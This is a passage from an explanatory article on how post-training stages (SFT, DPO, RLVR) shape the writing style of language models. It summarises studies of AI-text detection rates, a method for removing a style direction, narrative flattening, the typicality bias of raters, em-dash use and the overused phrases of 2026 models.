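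The researchers had base models and their tuned versions continue the openings of scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, the most accurate of their detectors, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts as AI writing and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% of the tuned models' texts and 2.9% of the base models'.

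Detectors probably learn mostly from the output of chat assistants, since that is what their customers want to catch. If so, a low detection rate for a base model means only that its text doesn't resemble an assistant's. The text may still differ from a person's, and a second measure suggests that it does. For each word in a text, Anand and colleagues found the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in a large collection of text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths. In all five kinds of writing, human texts had the longest average runs, followed by base models' texts and then tuned models' texts.

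The difference in prompts explains part of the gap between base and tuned models. When the base and tuned versions of three models received identical raw text, the tuned versions still had higher detection rates, by 31 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 51 for Llama-3.1-8B and 90 for Gemma-2-9B.

### Finding and removing a style direction

Anand and colleagues then looked for the style inside the models, using the kind of correction that Fein and colleagues applied to reward models. At each layer, they averaged the tuned model's internal numbers over the tokens it generated, did the same for the base model, and took the difference as a direction. Their method, which they call PASTA, removed whatever lay along this direction while the tuned model wrote, changing its writing without retraining.

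Each layer yields a different direction. The researchers generated text with each direction removed and chose the one whose removal gave the lowest Pangram rate. They needed only 25 prompts to choose it and tested the result on 500 others. The table shows six of the 11 models.

| Tuned model | Texts flagged by Pangram | After removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2% | 2.6% |
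| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8% | 26.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.0% | 62.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.6% | 89.8% |

The direction was chosen by its Pangram rate, which biases that rate downward, but two other detectors also flagged fewer texts from every model after the direction was removed. In a test of four models, removing the best of five random directions lowered Pangram's rate by at most 1.6 points, while removing the chosen direction lowered it by 70 to 99 points.

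The edited models mostly wrote more plainly. In one story, Qwen2.5-7B had written "The storm was upon us, rolling in like an endless ocean of dark clouds." With the direction removed, it wrote "The rain came down so hard as we walked through it."

The edits also lowered the quality of the writing. An LLM judge scored the edited texts about three-quarters of a point lower than the ordinary tuned texts on five-point scales for fluency and relevance. One edited Llama essay contained the phrase "we can't be the same like them". A stronger correction damaged the writing further. The direction therefore contains some of what makes tuned models fluent as well as their style, and an edited text may escape a detector because of its bad grammar rather than because it has lost the tuned style.

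### What the stages contributed

Anand and colleagues applied the method to successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B to compare training stages. The table shows by how many percentage points the removal reduced the share of texts that Pangram flagged. A negative number means Pangram flagged more texts after the removal.

| Kind of text | Tülu: SFT | Tülu: DPO | Tülu: RLVR | OLMo: SFT | OLMo: DPO | OLMo: final |
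|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College essays | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −6.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Fiction | 56.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| News | 12.3 | 12.0 | 28.3 | −23.3 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Opinion | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 59.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 22.0 | 14.0 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that SFT introduces the most stable signature, while the later stages add effects in particular domains, especially news and scientific abstracts. The Tülu figures fit this description, but the OLMo figures do not. After OLMo's SFT stage, the removal raised Pangram's rate in four of the five kinds of text.

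The measure is also a poor guide to how much style each stage added, because it records only how much of the detectable style the researchers could remove with a single direction. Pangram flagged 99% of the final Tülu model's texts, so the zeros in the later columns can't mean that the style had gone. Perhaps DPO spread the style over several directions or added features that the first direction doesn't capture. The detection rates of the unedited checkpoints would be more informative, but even they might not show a change once a detector flags nearly every text.

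In Lambert's Tülu 3 example, DPO turned plain prose into a longer answer with a list and bold labels. A reader would notice the difference at once, though a detector might flag both versions. A model's style can therefore keep developing after SFT has made it recognizable.

The checkpoints show when a style entered this model, but not where it came from. A style that appears after SFT may still come from raters, because demonstrations copied from another assistant can reflect the preferences of that assistant's raters.

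### Stories at four stages

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured style and variety directly at each stage of training. They gave four checkpoints of OLMo 32B the beginnings of published short stories and compared the model's continuations with the original text. The main results use 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

To measure how unevenly a story moves between topics, they turned each sentence into an embedding, recorded the size of each jump to the next one, and divided the standard deviation of the jumps by their average. The result is high if a story lingers on a subject and then changes abruptly, and low if it moves in even steps. For wording, they used embeddings designed to represent style rather than subject matter.

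| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

SFT and DPO both moved the model's style further from the human authors' style, while the last stage, RLVR, hardly changed it. This is plausible because RLVR rewards answers that a program can check and has little to do with prose. The large fall in variation at SFT is harder to interpret. Some of it is a gain in control, because the base model's style varied far more than the human authors' did, and some may come from the change of prompt.

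All the later checkpoints used the same prompt format, so the step from SFT to DPO is a cleaner comparison. The researchers also generated five continuations of each story beginning per checkpoint. After SFT, variation among the five was 83% of the base model's level, and after DPO and RLVR it was about 40%. In this model, SFT had already changed the style a good deal, but most of the loss of variety between repeated answers came with preference training.

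The model also stopped adapting its style to the story it was continuing. Besides *The New Yorker*, Li and colleagues used stories from writing workshops and from a free publishing site. The human writers' styles differed greatly between *The New Yorker* and the other two sources, by up to 0.61 on the same scale. In the final model's continuations, the largest distance between any two sources was 0.01.

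The base model's writing was more dramatic than the human authors', and post-training made it much less dramatic than theirs. A classifier labelled 47% of the base model's sentences as conflict, compared with about 20% of the human authors' sentences and 7.5% of the final model's. Neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% for the human authors.

Other models overshot much less than OLMo. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity was 41% in the *New Yorker* originals. Post-training lowered it from 67.6% to 38.9% in Qwen2.5-32B, from 68.4% to 35.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 55.1% to 32.8% in Gemma-3-12B. By this measure, all three tuned models were closer to the originals than their base versions were. Post-training appears to reduce drama generally, but the extreme flatness may be particular to OLMo. Li and colleagues did not ask readers which continuations they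 preferred, so their results don't show whether the flatter stories are worse.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

One explanation for the loss of variety is typicality bias, meaning that raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar. Li and colleagues attribute this argument to a 2025 paper by Zhang and others, a different team from the one that tested bold text and emojis. On this account, training on such preferences pushes a model towards its most typical answers, even when many answers would be equally good.

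The formula for ideal training shows how strong the effect could be. Take an answer's probability under the reference model as a measure of its familiarity, and suppose that raters' preferences add α·ln π_ref(y|x) to its reward (α here is the strength of the bias). For answers that are otherwise equally good, ideal training then gives

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose the reference model opens a story in one of two equally good ways, the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. With α = 0.1, raters would choose the more familiar opening only 51% of the time. Yet at β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, and the trained model uses that opening 69% of the time. At β = 0.02 the exponent is 6 and the share rises to 92%, so the model can start repeating a name or plot even if raters have no particular liking for it.

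A test of this claim has to separate familiarity from quality, because common phrasings may also be clearer. Researchers can take pairs of answers that raters scored as equally correct and check whether the raters still tended to prefer the one that a base model gives a higher probability. If they did, that would be evidence of the bias in that dataset. Researchers would need a further training experiment to show how much variety the bias removes.

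The stage results offer some support for this explanation, since variation between repeated continuations fell most at DPO, where a preference for familiar text would have its effect. Li and colleagues also cite Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who traced the names, settings and professions that recur in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. That finding points to the same stage, but a preference for certain stories could explain the repetition just as well as a general preference for the familiar.

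Other results don't fit a simple version of the theory. Conflict nearly disappeared from OLMo's stories, though it should have increased if training only strengthened whatever the base model did most. The text readers find familiar may, however, differ from the text a base model is most likely to produce. Some of the narrowing also happened during SFT, before any preference data. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* reports that newer tuned models wrote news with less varied grammar and vocabulary than older untuned ones, but the two groups differ in age as well as training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of raters.

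### An exception: em dashes in Llama

Post-training can also remove a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays each. The base version used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version used none in 9,241. Markdown features (headings, lists and bold text) fell from 28 to 5.

The base model produced only four em dashes, too few for a reliable rate, and one or two essays could account for most of the markdown. The absence of em dashes after tuning is better established, because two tuned Llama models produced none in about 40,000 words. Other companies' models differed widely. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words in essays on everyday topics, first with no instructions about format and then with instructions to write only prose, without markdown.

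| Writer | No instruction | Prose only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| People (eight published essays) | 3.23 | – |

Even when told not to use em dashes at all, GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words in a separate run.

Freeburg proposes that em dashes are a remnant of markdown. In his account, base models learn from web pages where dashes mark divisions in a document, and the em dash survives an instruction to write prose because it is also ordinary punctuation. RLHF then amplifies or suppresses the habit. The variation between companies suggests that post-training matters, but the experiment doesn't separate RLHF from SFT. The theory is also hard to refute because, as Freeburg acknowledges, it can explain a high rate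 as amplification and a low rate as suppression. He also discusses another explanation, that the models learned the habit from digitized nineteenth-century books, which used many em dashes.

Llama 3.1 8B also shows that a single punctuation mark is a poor guide to style. The tuned version used no em dashes, but in Anand and colleagues' test the AI-text detector Pangram still flagged 99.8% of its texts as AI-generated.

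### The habits of 2026 models

Em dashes have since become rare in the writing of OpenAI's newest models. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 10,000 articles on the same topics from each of nine models. The data come from Druck's employer, Graphite, a marketing firm that sells search-optimization services. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers, while Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as people did. Astra also used a group of well-known AI words and phrases, including "delve", 29% less often than people.

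Other habits were much stronger than in human writing:

- GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often.
- Claude Opus 5 made comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often.

A phrase that people hardly ever use can have a large ratio without appearing in every article by the model. The comparison is also between one model and many human authors. Each author probably has favourite phrases too, but these average out over 10,000 articles, while the model's add up. Comparing the model with a single prolific writer would show how unusual its habits are. Readers may still tire of them, because they encounter the model's prose in many places.

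The habits change from one version to the next. Druck found around 3,700 overused words and phrases in Astra's articles, slightly more than in those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the words and phrases that either model overused were overused by both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra did, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

Developers may be correcting the habits that users complain about most. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes because of users' preferences. OpenAI's filter for creature words was a similar correction. Such corrections don't necessarily make a model's writing more like people's overall. In Druck's data, Claude Opus 5's overall mix of words was closer to human writing than Claude Opus 4's, but GPT-6 Astra's was further from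 it than GPT-4.1's.
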